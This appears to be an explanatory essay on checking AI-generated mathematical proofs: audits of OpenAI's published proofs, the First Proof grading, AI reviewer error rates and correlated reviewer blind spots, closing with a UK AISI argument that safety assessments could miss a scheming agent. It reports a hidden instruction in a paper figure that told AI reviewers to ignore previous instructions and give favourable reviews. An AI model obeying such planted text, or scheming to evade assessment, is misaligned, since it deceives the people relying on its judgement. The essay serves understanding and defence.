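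The usual way to prove inequalities of Zhang and Yeung's kind is to add an extra variable. For any X and Y, there is a variable U that has the same joint distribution with X as Y does but is independent of Y given X. This is the *copy lemma*. The elemental inequalities for the enlarged set of variables can then imply new inequalities for the original ones. PSITIP can use the copy lemma, so it can prove some inequalities that ITIP misses.

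A user can't give ITIP a condition like positivity as an assumption, because "every combination of values is possible" is not a linear equation about entropies. The corrected version of the auditor's rule is true and takes a few lines to prove by hand, but it can't be expressed in ITIP.

### What no algorithm can decide

Better software can extend these methods but can't make them complete. Pearl and Paz conjectured that a finite list of axioms would capture every valid inference from some conditional independences to another. Milan Studený refuted this around 1990, but that left open whether some other procedure could decide which inferences are valid.

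Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a finite list of conditional independence statements implies another such statement. Each statement says that one group of variables is independent of a second group given a third. The list implies the other statement if any random variables with finitely many values that satisfy the list also satisfy that statement. Kühne and Yashfe (2022), in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*, independently proved that the problem is undecidable for discrete random variables.

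Part of Li's proof generalises the example of two coins and their xor. If three variables are pairwise independent and any two determine the third, their values fit together like an addition table. Enough of these tables, linked in the right way, can encode algebraic questions that mathematicians already knew were undecidable.

Any particular inference may still be within reach, and the chain rule settles many of them in one line. For a single causal graph, d-separation finds every independence that the graph implies, in time proportional to the number of arrows. But Li (2024) proved in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of graphs on the same variables, whether the two together imply a given conditional independence.

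Two graphs together can easily imply more than either does alone. If one graph is the chain X → Y → Z, then X is independent of Z given Y. If in another X and Y are independent, then by the chain rule X is independent of Y and Z together, which follows from neither graph alone. An agent that merges two teams' models of the same system needs inferences like this, and no procedure will find all of them. Li also points out that one can construct two graphs for which the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that a certain independence follows, though the graphs would be enormous.

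The approximate version of the independence problem is also undecidable. This follows from a result in *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* (Yashfe, 2025), which considers lists with one whole number for each subset of n variables. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such list, whether the joint entropies of n random variables can come arbitrarily close to it.

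The problem becomes decidable when there is a limit on how many values each variable can take, because it is then a finite question about polynomials. But *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) shows that it is still co-NEXPTIME-hard even if every variable is binary, which rules out any algorithm that is efficient on all inputs.

A search that tries two values per variable, then three, and so on will eventually find a counterexample to any false inference. But nobody can calculate in advance when to stop. If a formula gave an upper limit on the size of the smallest counterexample, searching up to that limit would decide every case, which Li's theorem rules out. So an agent that finds no counterexample among variables with up to ten values has not proved the inference, even if its search was exhaustive.

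## The human audit of OpenAI's ten proofs and an objection that was withdrawn

Anyone can check a counterexample like the one about sparse polynomials, but it refutes only the formula its author was looking at. In August 2026 two reviewers published a correct counterexample to a step in an AI-generated proof about probabilities. They later withdrew the objection because the formula had lost a symbol somewhere between OpenAI's PDF and the review, and the proof did not contain the step they had refuted.

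The proof was one of ten that OpenAI published on 1 August, all on long-standing open problems in fields from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean.

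### Eighteen assessments of ten chapters

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, report on a public review that they organised. By 27 August the reviewers had produced 23 documents, including 18 assessments of individual chapters, with at least one for every chapter. In the revised September version, the Sienickis list no confirmed substantive error in any of the principal results.

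This is weaker evidence than 18 independent approvals would be. Some reviewers wrote more than one document, the assessments vary a lot in depth, and several difficult steps have been only partly reconstructed. The Sienickis also contributed to the reviews they summarise, and they used generative AI to help check and write the summary. They say the documents do not show that people have independently reproduced all ten proofs.

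Chapter 8 needs the most further work. It determines the largest volume, in each dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it (in the plane, the maximum area is 4.5). The reviewers have not fully verified some of the steps that use mathematical analysis. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's Lean code supports the theorem as encoded but not these steps of the written argument.

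### A lemma about winning many rounds

The withdrawn objection concerned Chapter 6, which is about a game for two players who cannot communicate. A referee sends each player a question and decides from their answers whether they win. The players may share an entangled quantum state, which lets them coordinate in ways that shared random numbers would not. The problem is to determine how fast the chance of winning all n independent copies of the game falls as n grows, if even the best strategy for a single copy sometimes loses.

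The referee draws the questions for each copy independently, but the players' wins need not be independent, because they see all their questions before they answer. The chance of winning every copy therefore isn't simply the product of the chances of winning each one. According to MathWorld's *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Raz proved in 1998 that this chance falls exponentially as copies are added if the players have no entanglement, and Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at a slower, polynomial rate if they do. Chapter 6 proves an exponential fall for every finite game of this type.

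The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the players win all n rounds too often and uses this to build a strategy for a single game that wins more often than any strategy can. For this it needs a small set of rounds, D, such that players who have won every round in D will also win most of the others. The *greedy conditioning lemma* supplies the set. Write Wᵢ for winning round i, W̄ᵢ for losing it and W_D for winning every round in D. Starting with no rounds in D:

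1. Take the average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) over all the rounds outside D. This is the average chance of losing a remaining round, given wins in the chosen ones.
2. If the average is at most δ, stop.
3. Otherwise, at least one remaining round has a conditional chance of failure above δ, since numbers that are all at most δ can't have an average above δ. Add that round to D and go back to step 1.

Each addition makes it harder to win all the chosen rounds:

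P(W_D and Wᵢ) = P(W_D) × P(Wᵢ | W_D) < (1 − δ) × P(W_D).

After k additions, P(W_D) is therefore below (1 − δ)ᵏ. Players who win all n rounds also win the ones in D, so P(W_D) can't fall below the probability of winning all n rounds, and the process has to stop.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, the players win all of them with probability at least 1/1024, and δ = 0.1. Since 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00096, which is less than 1/1024, the process adds at most 65 rounds before it stops. Given wins in those rounds, the average chance of winning a remaining round is at least 90%.

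The process can stop much sooner. Suppose the players win everything with probability 1/1024 and otherwise win each round independently with probability 1/2. At first, they lose each round about half the time. Each win makes it more likely that they are in the case where they win everything, and after 12 wins the probability of that case is 80% by Bayes' rule. The chance of losing any other round is then half of the remaining 20%, or just under 10%, and the process stops.

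### The missing bar

Automatic text extraction dropped the bar from W̄ᵢ in the test that decides whether to continue. The original condition is

average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

but the reviewers worked from

average of P(Wᵢ | W_D) > δ.

With the altered condition, the process continues as long as the players have more than a 10% chance of *winning* a typical remaining round. The next step is still to find a round they have more than a 10% chance of *losing*, and there may not be one.

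In their note of 3 August, Sienicki and Sienicki proved this with an example in which the players win both of two rounds with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose both. The average chance of winning is 0.95, so the altered test continues. But the chance of losing each round is only 0.05, so there is no round to add. The original test compares 0.05 with 0.1 and correctly stops at once.

The counterexample is valid, but it refutes a sentence that nobody at OpenAI wrote. The note's corrected proof used the test that was already in the PDF. The Sienickis had guessed that a complement sign was missing, but they wrongly thought it was missing from the printed proof.

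They had been careful in other ways, giving the page number and a checksum, a code that identifies the exact version of a file. But a checksum can't confirm that a formula was copied completely from the file, and they would have seen the bar if they had looked at the page. They also said that the supposed error was easy to repair and did not refute the chapter's main theorem.

The note concluded that a plausible AI-generated argument can hide a reversal between an event and its complement. That is true in general, and such a reversal is hard to spot even in a calculation as simple as the one about the deception detector, but this proof did not contain one. Some web pages still repeat the original claim, so readers can find the objection without learning that it was withdrawn.

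### Reviewers that read extracted text

AI reviewers are especially prone to this problem because they often receive a paper as extracted text. In many PDFs, a bar over a symbol is a drawn line rather than a character, so a program that extracts only characters will leave it out.

Better mathematics would not help a reviewer whose extracted file contains a wrong formula. A symbolic checker would confirm the counterexample, and one could prove in Lean that the altered step is invalid. Ten AI reviewers given the same file might all report the same error, but their agreement would add almost no evidence because they would all have read the same wrong formula.

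Extraction could also hide a real error. If a manuscript wrongly included a bar, extraction could remove it, and the reviewer would approve a correct formula that is not in the manuscript.

It can even add text that human readers don't see. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that someone hid an instruction in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It told AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and review the paper favourably. The publisher has retracted the paper.

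A reviewer should therefore compare a formula with an image of the page or the LaTeX source before reporting that it is wrong. This matters most when a one-symbol change would repair the proof. In Chapter 6, everything after the test made sense if the test was about failure. Either a misprint or a copying error could cause this, and a reviewer can't tell which from the mathematics alone.

Before approving a proof, a reviewer needs to do the same check on the formulas the argument depends on. Otherwise the reviewer has approved the extracted text, which may differ from the proof other people will use.

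Sienicki and Sienicki now recommend keeping a record of every stage from the AI's argument to the final review, including any text extraction. They also want withdrawn objections to stay public, along with the reasons for withdrawing them, so that a later reviewer with the same faulty text can find out why the objection fails.

### Errors, gaps and unfinished checks

The audit distinguishes four outcomes that a word like "problem" would blur:

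- *Confirmed error*: a reviewer has shown that something in the proof is wrong.
- *Unresolved gap*: a step does not follow from what the proof provides, and nobody has yet filled the gap or shown that the step is false.
- *Omission*: the text leaves out something it should contain, such as a condition or a routine argument.
- *Incomplete verification*: the reviewers have not finished checking.

Incomplete verification means that the reviewer didn't finish checking the proof, not that the proof has a gap. If a reviewer runs out of time in the middle of Chapter 8, that is no reason to think the chapter is either right or wrong.

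The objection to Chapter 6 was first classed as a confirmed error, although the reviewers had shown only that a formula was false. Confirming an error also requires showing that the formula is in the proof.

Later work on the same result can also be weaker confirmation than it seems. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) strengthens Chapter 6's theorem on parallel repetition, which means playing many copies of a game at once. If the best strategy for one game loses with probability ε, OpenAI's theorem guarantees that the probability of winning every copy decays at a rate proportional to ε¹³ for small ε. The new paper improves this to ε³, which makes the guaranteed rate ten billion times larger at ε = 0.1, apart from constant factors. But it uses the greedy conditioning lemma and two other results from Chapter 6 without proving them again, so it would inherit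 any mistake in them.

*Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a proof on Anthropic's website, establishes exponential decay by a different method. It adds blank questions to the game, applies an older theorem about games of that kind, and transfers the bound back to the original game. This supports the conclusion of Chapter 6 even if OpenAI's argument is flawed. The proof doesn't use the greedy conditioning lemma, so it isn't evidence for that lemma, which has its own short proof that readers can check.

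### The theorem and the announcement

The audit also distinguishes the *formal theorem* from the *published theorem* in the manuscript and the *advertised achievement* in the company's announcement. Lean checked only the formal theorem, and the announcement may contain claims that are not mathematical.

OpenAI's announcement first said the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Mathematicians disputed this, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller said the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and he accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio and colleagues traced the key step of the group theory chapter to papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed the wording and said it was meeting the standards expected of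 human mathematicians.

None of these complaints implies that a theorem is false. Other mathematicians have reused the mechanism of the group theory proof, which the audit counts in the proof's favour. But a reader who relied on the first announcement would have misunderstood what the model contributed.

The same distinction would matter for a safety result. A developer could have a Lean proof about a simplified monitor, a paper about a more realistic one and an announcement that its AI system is safe. Each could make a stronger claim than the one before, and even a flawless review of the Lean proof would not support the other two.

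OpenAI described the ten results as a selection, and Willison (2026) noted on the day of the release that the company had not said how many problems the model had tried without success. So even if all ten proofs were correct, we could not infer from them how often the model's proofs are right.

### What referees found when they graded every attempt

The First Proof project avoids this kind of selection. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, run AI systems on them, and have experts grade every solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ten problems and four publicly available systems. One run failed for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

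Thirty referees spent two days at Harvard grading the solutions. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. An error is minor if the referee is confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. By this standard, the supposed error in the greedy conditioning lemma would have been minor if it had been real.

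For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. The counts are ranges because some solutions were close to the boundary for a pass.

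These figures describe systems from May 2026. Companies have released much stronger models since, but those may still make the same kinds of mistake. The referees often found solutions with great detail on the routine parts and little on the hardest step. Some solutions had only a claim that the step was standard, and others had citations to papers that did not contain the result. A reviewer who samples steps at random would mostly see the careful parts, so it makes more sense to start with the hardest step.

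One of the ten was a probability problem about a weighted average of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average has mean p. The task was to find every p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

Three equal weights show that p = 0.4 fails. The average reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the three variables are 1, and the probability of that is

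3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. Similar examples rule out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Small values of p are much harder. The mathematicians who set the problem had a proof only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that covering everything up to 1/3 could be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, correctly ruled out the large values. Its proof for the small values depended on a false comparison lemma, to which the referees constructed a counterexample. The solution presented this lemma and another as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the papers it cited. All three referees recommended rejection. The attempt cost $637.

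The best system's solution passed. It ruled out the same large values and also proved that the inequality holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k for k of at least 6. The referees thought the second family was new. They asked for minor revisions, partly because the solution lacked the link to the old conjecture, which would also have given the result for tiny p.

Companies can also misjudge their own models' proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at all ten problems in First Proof's first batch and initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed the proof was wrong.

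Abouzaid says in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) that the difficulty of checking the solutions was a main finding of the second batch. Some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to make sense of them.

### One sign error in 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, far too many for this kind of grading. It withdrew three of them a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

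All three withdrawals were due to the same sign error. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript, so the number of withdrawals overstates the number of mistakes. An automated research agent that builds on its own earlier results can likewise spread one error through many papers, and checking the rest of a proof carefully won't save it if it relies on a faulty lemma.

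OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, others only clarified assumptions, and one replaced an outdated citation. The three withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of the release, and the 17 that were withdrawn or revised make up 2.4%.

Neither figure is an error rate comparable with First Proof's grades. First Proof's referees also graded failed attempts, whereas OpenAI published results for fewer than a tenth of the problems the model had tried. The October figures also include only the mistakes people had found within about a day. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

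First Proof's 30 referees each spent two days grading 39 solutions in total. At that pace, grading 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time, or more than seven working weeks for the same 30 people. It would take longer if the manuscripts exceed the 12 pages that First Proof allowed.

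## AI agents auditing a proof about random rotations

Experts can't read proofs as fast as AI systems write them, so some researchers have AI agents check the proofs too. In *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, Tianle Liu (2026) presented a proof of a theorem about random rotations. AI agents had found the proof and then looked for flaws in it. The paper appeared on 29 August, and Liu withdrew it on 1 September, saying that the main result needed further rigorous verification.

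### How quickly random rotations mix

Kac's walk builds a random rotation in n dimensions. At each step, we pick two of the n coordinate axes at random and rotate by a random angle in the plane they span. In three dimensions, this means repeatedly turning a globe by a random angle about one of three fixed axes. After enough steps, all orientations are almost equally likely. The walk has *mixed* when its total variation distance from a uniformly random rotation is at most 1/4, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than 1/4 between the two.

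This takes at least about n²/2 steps. A rotation in n dimensions has N = n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and each step contributes one random angle. After fewer than N steps, the possible results have zero volume in the space of rotations, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area, so the distance is still 1. For n = 100, N is 4,950.

The hard part is showing that not many more steps are needed. In *Kac's walk on rotation matrices mixes in n² log n steps* (April 2026), Pillai and Smith improved their earlier bound of n⁴ log n to n² log n and conjectured that this is the true order. Liu's theorem removes the logarithm, so it would refute their conjecture.

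Earlier work had shown how to bring two copies of the walk very close together from any starting points, but this does not make the total variation distance small. For example, a variable that always equals 0 is close to one that always equals 0.001, yet the total variation distance between them is 1. Pillai and Smith therefore add tiny random changes to the angles and prove that these spread in all N directions, which smooths out the remaining gap. Liu's argument sharpens this smoothing and is meant to show that after cN steps the total variation distance is at most a constant divided by c, apart from terms that vanish as n grows.

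A theorem like this is hard to check because the whole improvement is a factor of log n, which is only about 7 when n is 1,000, so one overlooked logarithm in the estimates would erase it. Much of the manuscript is bookkeeping to ensure that no factor of 1/N is counted twice. Because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, it also can't be refuted with one exact calculation, which is how the agents refuted the lemma about sparse polynomials.

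### Four days of search and repair

Liu mainly used OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The search for a proof took about three days, and repairs took about one more. Agents working in parallel were assigned to attack intermediate claims. Some of these claims were false and stronger than the proof needed, and they were removed after counterexamples were found. Later, a collaborator had Claude Opus 5 audit the proof twice. The manuscript ends with a table of what each stage of the argument depends on.

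Liu treats agreement among the agents as a reason to check a claim further, not as proof. This is sensible because most of the agents ran the same model on the same draft and could easily have accepted the same mistake for the same reason.

Liu reviewed the manuscript and its sources and took responsibility for any remaining errors. Nobody else seems to have published a check. The withdrawal notice doesn't name an error, so the proof may be correct, repairable or beyond repair. We know only that Liu was not confident enough to keep the claim up after several days of adversarial review by AI agents and two further audits by another company's model.

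A second proof of the n² bound appeared in September. *Resolvent characteristics and quadratic mixing of Kac's walk on SO(n)* (2026), written with substantial help from GPT-6 Astra, treats Liu's result as unestablished and uses none of its estimates. It shows that 26,600N steps suffice when n is large enough. That is less than N ln n only if n has more than 11,500 digits, so the theorem is of little use for any walk that someone could simulate.

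If the second proof is right, the theorem is true even if the first has errors. But the proofs are not fully independent, because both came from OpenAI models, both smooth the distribution by integrating by parts over the angles, and the second proof's author knew the answer Liu had claimed. Models sometimes "prove" false statements when asked to, so the second proof is weaker evidence than a proof from a group that reached n² without knowing Liu's answer. No independent check of this proof seems to have appeared either.

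### Ten rounds with a panel of reviewers

*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a more elaborate review process in Algorithmist, a system built on GitHub Copilot in which some agents write proofs and code and others review them. One reviewer looks for gaps in the proof, another for bugs in the code, and another for extreme inputs that break the method. A fourth, called the alignment reviewer, checks whether the result still answers the original question. A meta reviewer combines the reports into a decision. Kulkarni assigned different models to different roles, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly every result took about ten rounds and close to a million tokens.

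The system's best catch was in a 2020 paper on differential privacy that Kulkarni had co-written. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output:

P(output in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without the person) + δ,

and the same with the two databases swapped, where ε and δ are small. The task was to publish as many items as possible from users' private lists. The 2020 method gives each item a total weight, adds random noise and publishes the items above a threshold. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that one user can make to the weights. For one way of assigning the weights, the paper claimed that this change is never more than 1. Algorithmist found a counterexample with only three items.

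The proof had treated a certain matrix of derivatives as block diagonal, with non-zero entries only in square blocks along the diagonal. The most such a matrix can stretch a vector is the most that any one of its blocks can. But the actual matrix also had non-zero entries below the blocks, which can increase the stretching. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (½, 1) has only ones on its diagonal, but it turns the vector (1, 0), of length 1, into (1, ½), of length about 1.12. The 2020 paper's authors also acknowledge the flaw.

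Algorithmist also showed why an apparent improvement to a related method is not private. The change halves the publication threshold for items that occur in the private data. If only one user has an item, removing that user doubles the item's threshold. In Algorithmist's example, this changes the probability of one output by a factor of more than 651, compared with at most 1.2 under a uniform threshold.

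We know less about what the reviewers missed. Kulkarni doesn't name a specific error that survived the final round, but warns that gaps may remain. For some of the clustering results, Kulkarni sanity-checked the proofs without verifying every line. The early drafts had substantial problems in nearly all cases, but without a list of all the errors, we can't tell what share the reviewers found.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

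To measure that share, researchers need proofs that experts have already marked. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, for which experts had located the errors. They gave these to eleven models and settings, including the following:

| Model | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% |
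| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a correct proof, but it accepted most of the incorrect ones. These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers had selected proofs on which an AI verifier kept changing its verdict. Newer models may also do better.

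A model can be partly lucky when it correctly rejects a wrong proof. GPT-5.5's success rate on wrong proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when the researchers also required its explanation to match the experts'. So in about a quarter of its correct rejections, it had not properly explained what was wrong.

The balance between accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones depends heavily on the instructions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong proofs) by 27.3%.

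They also looked at why models accept bad proofs. Sometimes the model restates the flawed step in its own words and approves it. Sometimes it identifies a missing justification, makes one up and treats it as part of the proof. One of the better prompts makes use of this second behavior by asking the model to repair the proof, and then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

Other tests found similarly large differences between models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, while DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of 53 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct ones.

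*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports better results from an agent that checks every step. The agent found the fatal flaw in all ten wrong proofs and passed eight of the eleven correct ones. With only ten wrong proofs, though, a reviewer that misses 10% of errors would still catch all of them about a third of the time. In one false alarm, the agent objected to a proof that divided by matrix entries that the stated definition allowed to be zero. The human expert had followed an unwritten convention that they were positive. The same objection might be useful when checking a safety theorem.

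These figures aren't broken down by the model family that wrote the proof, so they don't show whether models are more lenient towards their own family's work. Overall approval rates wouldn't show this either, since a family that writes better proofs deserves more approvals. A fair test would compare approval rates for *wrong* proofs, preferably with errors that are about equally hard to spot.

### What three approvals are worth

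Suppose that a fifth of proofs are wrong, that each reviewer misses 30% of errors, and that correct proofs always pass. Out of 1,000 proofs, 200 are wrong. If the reviewers err independently, three of them all miss the error in 0.3³ = 2.7% of the wrong proofs, which is 5.4 proofs. All 800 correct proofs pass, so

P(wrong | three approvals) = 5.4 / (5.4 + 800) ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose that a fifth of the errors are invisible to every reviewer, but each reviewer still misses 30% of errors overall. The share m that a reviewer misses among the visible errors must satisfy

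0.2 + 0.8m = 0.3, so m = 0.125.

The 40 proofs with invisible errors always pass. Of the other 160 wrong proofs, 160 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.3 pass. So

P(wrong | three approvals) = 40.3 / (40.3 + 800) ≈ 4.8%.

The reviewers have the same individual record in both cases, but the remaining risk is seven times as high in the second. More reviewers barely help:

| Number of approvals | Chance of error if reviewers err independently | Chance of error if a fifth of errors are invisible |
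|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 4.8% |

The first calculation assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are *conditionally* independent, given that the proof is wrong. Over all proofs, the verdicts are dependent in both cases, because every reviewer approves the correct ones. Testing the assumption therefore requires measuring, among wrong proofs only, how often a second reviewer misses an error that the first missed. This rate is 30% under conditional independence and (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²) / 0.3, or about 71%, in the second case.

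This can happen even if every error is detectable, as long as some are harder to spot than others. An error that one reviewer has missed is more likely to be a hard one, so the next reviewer is more likely to miss it too. The same reasoning applies to a safety assessment that combines several pieces of evidence with a shared flaw.

Naik and colleagues provide some evidence of such dependence. They had Claude Code search for prompts that would help a small model, GPT-OSS-120B, find the errors in 140 wrong proofs. The strictest prompt found 108 and twelve prompts together found 137. Suppose the other eleven had each caught only half of the errors, independently. The chance of an error escaping all twelve would then have been

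32/140 × 0.5¹¹ ≈ 0.01%,

and we would expect almost certainly none among 140, but three escaped. Different prompts clearly helped, but less than independent ones would have. (Even this result is flattering, because the search had tuned the prompts on these same proofs. On the other hand, another model had labelled the errors, so some of the three could be labelling mistakes.)

Taking a majority vote over many runs of the same reviewer won't correct a mistake the reviewer makes in most runs. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that if each check is right with probability at least 2/3, a majority vote over N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). For 101 checks, that is less than 0.4%. But the 2/3 has to hold for the particular proof being checked, not just on average across proofs. If the model approves a flawed proof in 60% of runs,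 a majority of 101 runs will approve it about 98% of the time. Lu also points out that correlated judgements don't meet the independence condition.

Requiring unanimity is better for catching errors. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if all eight passes of their specially trained verifier approve it. The flawed proof that the model approves 60% of the time would get eight approvals in only 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of cases. Unanimity also causes more false alarms. A correct proof that the model rejects in 5% of runs would fail this test about a third of the time. And a flawed proof that the model approves in every run passes under either rule. In the test of step-level verification, the ordinary GPT-5.4 reviewers did repeatedly approve some of the same wrong proofs.

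### Getting reviewers to miss different errors

Suppose a fifth of errors are invisible to one kind of reviewer, and three reviewers of that kind have already approved a proof. Approval from a fourth would reduce the chance of error only from 4.80% to 4.77%. Now suppose the fourth reviewer is worse and misses half of all errors, but catches half of the ones the others can't detect. Its approval would reduce the chance of error to about 2.5%. So a weaker reviewer can be worth adding if it makes different mistakes.

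The easiest way to try this is to use another model family, as both Kulkarni and Liu's collaborator did. It probably helps, but different model families are trained on much of the same literature. When GPT-6.1 Sol relied on a false theorem published in 1996, a model from another company could have been trained on the same theorem and accepted the step.

Giving reviewers different tasks makes more of a difference. An agent that looks for a counterexample has to work with the statement itself, and anyone can check a counterexample it finds, as with the three items in the privacy proof. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the statement is true, especially for a theorem like Liu's that no single calculation can refute. Another agent can try to derive the result without seeing the original proof, so that a wrong argument can't mislead it the way wrong arguments misled the models that Avena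 and colleagues tested.

Hiding the proof is impractical for a whole research paper, because the reviewer would have to solve an open problem from scratch. But it can work for a single lemma. An agent could receive one of Liu's estimates, with all its assumptions, and try to prove or refute it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a model rewrites a proof as separate modules and then checks each one. A reviewer who sees only one module can't be swayed by how plausible the whole proof sounds.

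That reviewer also can't see whether the modules fit together. The 2025 natural latents proof failed because two sound steps didn't. In Liu's proof, a factor of 1/N that two lemmas each use once would look fine to anyone who checks the lemmas separately. At least one reviewer therefore has to read the whole argument, and will see all of the author's reasoning.

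## The UK AI Security Institute's argument about undetected errors in automated alignment research

Deciding whether to deploy an AI system requires combining many theorems, experiments and evaluations into a judgement about that system, so even a correct proof is only one input. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this judgement could be catastrophically wrong even if none of the AI agents doing the research tries to sabotage it. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

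### One probability for each generation

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align the next. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. Every round ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

An agent is *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. To justify deployment, the estimated probability that an agent is not scheming must be high and calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems rated 99% safe is scheming. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people can judge that research.

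The argument that such an assessment could be badly wrong has four steps:

1. Nobody can safely find out what a powerful system would do by giving it the chance to cause serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models.
2. Judging what these substitutes reveal about the real system is a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*. It has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed.
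3. Agents that learn from this judgement will make systematic errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss them because they share the same flaws.
4. Other sciences eventually correct such errors through experience. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. In alignment, the experience that exposes an overconfident assessment could be the deployment of a scheming system.

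The fourth step is less worrying for pure theory, because people can find a mistake in a theorem without deploying anything, as readers did with the first natural latents proof. The danger is that an assessment will rely on the theorem before anyone finds the mistake.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every result in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. The paper gives no figures, but a simple model shows how large the effect of a shared assumption can be.

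Suppose that the probability of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper reports a test that a non-scheming agent always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time, independently. If the theory is wrong, a scheming agent always passes. Each paper correctly states a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, so a scheming agent passes any single test with probability

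0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

Agent N+1 passes all ten. An assessor who treats the papers as independent multiplies ten factors of 0.55 and gets

P(scheming | ten passes) = 0.2 × 0.55¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.55¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%.

But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten. A scheming agent therefore passes every test with probability 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, and the correct answer is

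0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%.

The risk is almost 40 times what the assessor thinks, although no paper overstated its own result. A thousand more papers based on this theory would leave the risk at 2.4%, just as adding reviewers who share a blind spot barely helps. One paper based on a different but equally doubtful theory would nearly halve the risk.

The shared assumption is known in this example, but real assessors may not know what their evidence has in common. Checking papers in pairs can miss the dependence, as the two coins and their xor show. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out fail together.

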